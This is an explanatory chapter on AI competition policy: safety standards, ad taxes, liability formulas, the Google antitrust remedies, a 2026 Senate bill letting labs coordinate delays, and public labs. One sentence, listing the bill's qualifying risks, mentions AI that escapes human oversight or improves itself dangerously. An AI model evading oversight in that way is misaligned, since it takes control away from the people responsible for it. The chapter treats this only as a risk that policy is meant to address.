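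## Rules that remove the advantage

A company that makes a safety promise gives its rivals an advantage unless they make the same promise. A law can bind all of them at once and remove the gain from the less safe practice. Some other rules leave that gain in place but stop it from growing into a larger lead. Others let companies agree to slow down together.

### Standards and bans

A *minimum standard* sets a level of safety that no seller may fall below. If every developer has to filter out requests for help with weapons, none can gain by dropping its filter. Anthropic's newer filter refuses only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so a law requiring such filters would burden careful firms very little.

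Tsoy finds that a minimum standard raises spending on safety, whether it binds the AI provider or the businesses that build on its model. In an earlier model that Tsoy cites, with one provider and one business, a weak standard could lower that spending, but this doesn't happen in Tsoy's model. However, a strict standard reduces profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or make the provider leave the market.

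Small providers are likely to leave the market first, because many compliance costs are the same for a firm of any size. Suppose the required tests cost $100 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $500 million. The standard raises the size a firm needs to survive, so it could close a small developer that was already careful.

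Lawmakers can exempt small companies from safety rules, but in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, newcomers already win customers because the public holds them to a lower standard. Exempting weak models is safer than exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on advanced AI combines the two approaches. It covers only developers that train models with an enormous amount of computing power, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

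A standard also needs a penalty larger than what a company gains by breaking it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a 2026 federal bill would require safety reports before the release of new frontier models, audits by licensed outsiders, and a penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model a month early was worth about $400 million, so the fine alone would not deter a company from releasing early, though bad publicity might.

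A ban that covers everyone can even leave the industry better off. American cigarette makers spent heavily on television commercials, partly to win smokers from one another. In 1969 they offered to stop together if Congress would protect them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the commercials from January 1971. The companies saved money, and none lost customers to a rival that kept advertising. Broadcasters also stopped showing most of the anti-smoking messages they had been required to air, and cigarette consumption per adult rose slightly over the next two years.

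That history supports the suspicion of regulatory capture that David Sacks and others have raised about AI. But companies may also want a common rule because it relieves competitive pressure, as UChicago Harris points out, so a company's support is weak evidence about whether a rule is good. Looking at whom the rule would hurt is more useful. The leading labs could easily meet a requirement that every developer write long reports, but having to test new models before using them for research would slow them down where they have the most to gain.

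### Taxing advertising

A ban on ads in chatbots would remove the edge, along with the money that pays for free versions. A tax on those ads would remove part of the edge. Maryland has taxed digital advertising since 2022, at rates of up to 10% for the largest companies. At the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year in ad revenue, a 10% tax on all of OpenAI's ads would take $200 million and lower the edge from 4% of revenue to 3.6%.

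The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a much heavier tax: 50% of a company's digital ad revenue above $500 million a year. That would take $750 million from OpenAI and lower its edge to 2.5%. If we treat these percentages as edges in the two-firm model with φ = 0.9, the less safe firm would end up 28% larger than the careful one instead of 48% larger. With φ at 1 or above, the less safe firm could still take the whole market, but it would take longer.

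These figures understate how much the tax would hurt, because it falls on revenue rather than profit. If selling and running ads costs half of what they bring in, a 50% tax leaves no profit on revenue above the threshold. But companies can pass some of the tax on. When Britain introduced a 2% tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to the bills of advertisers there.

The $500 million threshold would exempt a search engine the size of DuckDuckGo from the tax. The tax would also miss some of the behaviour that worries critics of advertising, since a company that earns its money from subscriptions can still train its chatbot to flatter people.

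### Making the seller pay for harm

Liability can remove the advantage of practices that nobody thought to ban, because the company pays for the harm whatever caused it. Choi and colleagues work out how large the payment should be. In their model, a single firm decides whether to release an untested product. If the product is safe, the firm earns 1 and consumers gain C. If it is unsafe, with probability λ, it does harm D to society and the firm pays L.

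The firm expects to gain from release if (1 − λ) is greater than λL. Society gains if (1 − λ)(1 + C) is greater than λD. Dividing the second condition by (1 + C) makes its left side the same as the firm's, so the two agree when

L = D / (1 + C)

Suppose the profit is $1 billion, the benefit to consumers is another $1 billion and the harm is $10 billion. The right liability is then $5 billion.

| Liability | The firm releases if the risk is below | Result |
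|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 29% | It releases some products that do more harm than good on average |
| $5 billion | 17% | It releases a product exactly when society gains |
| $10 billion | 9% | It withholds some products that do more good than harm on average |

The firm should pay for only half the harm because it receives only half the benefit, so full liability would make it too cautious. The victims would need another source of compensation for the rest of their losses. The formula is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how much consumers gain from a chatbot. If they gained $9 billion instead of $1 billion, the right liability would fall to $1 billion.

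Even the right level of liability does not stop a race. Suppose a product has a 17.5% chance of being unsafe and liability is $5 billion. If two firms release early instead of waiting for perfect tests, they lose a combined $50 million on average and society loses $100 million. But if the first mover keeps 60% of the market, as in the earlier release-timing example, going first is worth about $80 million in later profits, so both firms release early.

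Raising liability to about $5.7 billion would stop this race, but to set that amount, a court would have to know what the head start was worth. Reducing the first mover's share from 60% to 53% would also stop it. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader, and more computing power for academic researchers, who may build AI in more varied ways. They doubt that governments have enough control over these things, so they see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act. Supporting open-weight models also has a drawback, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous once its weights are public.

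Bankruptcy limits liability further, since a company cannot pay more than it has. If a firm has only $2 billion, a liability of $5 billion deters it no more than one of $2 billion, and it will release a product with a risk of up to 33%. At a risk of 25%, it expects to gain $250 million while society expects to lose $1 billion. A richer rival with the same product would expect to lose $500 million, so it would wait. Liability can therefore give an advantage to a reckless firm with few assets.

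Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, because insurers could charge careless firms more. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after a major accident. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. An AI catastrophe might be too large for any insurer, as Anthropic has warned its investors, and a disaster that killed most people would leave nobody to sue. Rules meant to prevent harm on that scale have to apply before a product is released.

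### Stopping a lead from growing

Competition law can weaken the feedback loops that turn a small edge into a large one. The American search case against Google is the best test so far. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, then decided on the remedies in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

| Google's advantage | What the court ordered | What the court refused |
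|---|---|---|
| Default placement | No exclusive contracts, and no payments that depend on keeping a Google product in place for more than a year | A ban on paying for placement; screens that ask users to choose a search engine |
| User data | Google must share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors | Sharing data on ads |
| Better results and more advertisers | Google must supply search results and search ads to those competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms | Giving advertisers more detailed data on searches |
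| Control of a browser and a phone system | Google may not make the licence for its app store depend on placement of its search engine, browser or AI products | A forced sale of Chrome, and a possible later sale of Android |

The judgment lasts six years. The government had asked for up to ten and Google for three. The judgment also covers Google's Gemini app, because the court wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from spreading to AI.

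The court refused to ban the payments mainly because phone makers and browser developers depend on them. That leaves most of the advertising loop intact. Google has to compete for each default more often, but it can still outbid everyone with its ad revenue. The court's refusal to require choice screens probably matters less, since Allcott and colleagues' experiment found that making people choose a search engine changed little.

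The other remedies make it easier to compete with Google, but not necessarily to be more careful than Google. An ad-free engine could use the shared data and search results. But a rival that also shows Google's ads will have more money, so the remedies may favour ad-funded companies like DuckDuckGo over ad-free ones like Kagi. Sharing search records can also expose users' private lives unless someone removes identifying details first.

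By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the remedies had helped a rival. Google appealed in January and asked the court to pause the sharing of data, results and ads. It did not try to delay the limits on its contracts, according to PYMNTS. In May Mehta called the request premature. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualified competitors were still unsettled. According to MLex (2026), the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask for a pause again.

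The government has appealed too. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that federal enforcers wanted to stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. The states made a similar request in October. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that, without a ban, Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December, more than six years after it began.

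In July 2026 the European Union ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that search the web (Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. The licences start in January 2027. Google wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries, which would have left out many of the rare searches on which small engines have the least data (Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Rivals will have to pass outside audits, and DuckDuckGo has asked who will check the figures that Google reports about itself (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

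*Interoperability*, or making rival products work together, is a stronger remedy where network effects keep users from leaving. In the earlier example, a user preferred an ad-free social network only after 40% of her friends had moved there. If the old network had to pass messages to and from the new one, she could reach all 100 friends from either. The ad-free network would then be worth $12 a month to her and the old one $10, so she could leave before any of her friends did. Such a rule would have helped Ello far more than its charter did. EU law already requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that request it.

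In September 2026, another American court ordered interoperability in a separate case about Google's advertising technology. The US Department of Justice calls this substantial relief (*Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google*, 2026). In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law, but neither broke up the company. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

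For AI developers, these remedies work better against some loops than others. Limits on default contracts could keep the market for personal assistants open if they take effect before one company has most of the users. Data sharing would do less, because user data isn't the main source of improvement in chatbots. Requiring labs to share their research methods would weaken the strongest loop, but it would also give dangerous capabilities to less careful developers.

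### Permission to slow down together

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. The obvious answer is an agreement between the labs, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay new models looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply.

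Wanting to protect the public is a weak legal defence for an agreement that limits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. Judges also have reason to distrust rivals who cooperate on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

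Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI developers do not work together to reduce risks or to allow enough time to vet new models. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove that fear. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) also mentions other frontier risks.

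The bill's text is much broader than Banks's description. The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and also agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI. The risks that justify this include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. A joint pause in training could therefore qualify. An earlier House version, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered exchanges of information to coordinate delays, while the Senate bill covers the agreements themselves.

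The bill would not protect an agreement to keep ads or flattery out of chatbots, since neither is on its list of risks. It also has several safeguards against cartels:

- Before they start, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they want to reduce and what they plan to restrict. They do not need its approval.
- Reducing that risk must be their exclusive purpose, apart from an insubstantial part. If somebody sues, the companies have to prove this.
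- The government can still ask a court to stop the agreement if it would probably increase the overall risk.

The second safeguard could make companies hesitate. An opposing lawyer could quote Amodei's remark about keeping commercial advantage as evidence of a second purpose. The notices would also stay secret, so neither the public nor a lab outside the agreement could see what the companies had promised.

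Legal permission might let companies write an enforceable contract, but it would not itself make them keep an agreement. In the earlier AGI example, a firm could raise its payoff from 0.38 to 0.43 by secretly speeding up. A penalty above 0.05 would remove that temptation if the firm were sure to be caught. If the chance of being caught were only one in five, the penalty would have to be above 0.25. By raising that chance, outside auditors could make an agreement work with much smaller penalties.

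AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill was introduced in the Senate on 23 July and lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Mergers and a public developer

Governments could also change who competes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers between developers or a cautious public developer can make society better off "in some environments".

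Mergers lower the risk in the earlier AGI example but raise it in Polborn's model, so a government that encouraged them would have to know which of the two was more realistic. It would also give up the lower prices and wider choice that competition brings.

Suppose a public lab joins two private firms in the AGI example. It has the same resources as each of them but puts only 5% into speed. The risk falls only slightly, from 14.3% to 13.7%, because each private firm is now less likely to win and so takes a little less care. Replacing one of three private firms with the public lab lowers the risk more, from 18% to 14%. A public lab therefore helps most if it replaces a private competitor, for instance by hiring its staff or using its chips.

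This assumes that the public lab is cautious. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a lab under the same government might be less careful than the private ones. A public lab would also need a budget of many billions of dollars a year to have a real chance of winning.

### Rivals outside the rules

A national law may move the advantage to companies abroad. Choi and colleagues think international competition makes AI regulation hard to carry out. They cite the American government's promise to cut red tape and European proposals to delay parts of the AI Act. How easily a foreign company can avoid the law depends on which practice it restricts.

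| Less safe practice | Rule that fits it | Can a foreign company escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Ads in chatbots | A tax, or a ban on the worst kinds | Hardly, because the users and most of the advertisers are in the country |
| Keeping users through defaults or network effects | Contract limits and interoperability | Hardly, if it wants to sell there |
| Early release | Required tests, backed by liability and insurance | Only by staying out of the market, or by having nothing there for a court to seize |
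| No filters against weapons misuse | A minimum standard | Yes, by publishing an open-weight model |
| Skipping tests on internal research models | Audits and an agreement between the leading labs | Yes, because it sells nothing until later |

The first three rows are reassuring because a country can set conditions for everyone who sells to its people. A government can also ban cloud companies from hosting open-weight models that lack safeguards, but it cannot stop people from running downloaded copies on their own machines.

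Internal research is the hardest case. A rule that slowed American labs by a tenth would set them back a little over a month each year. If foreign developers were four months behind and kept their own pace, they would catch up in just over three years. A single delay of a few weeks would leave most of the lead intact. So a country can exercise some caution alone without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. For longer slowdowns, Choi and colleagues suggest cooperation between the United States and China, like the Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a lab had skipped a test than to count missiles.
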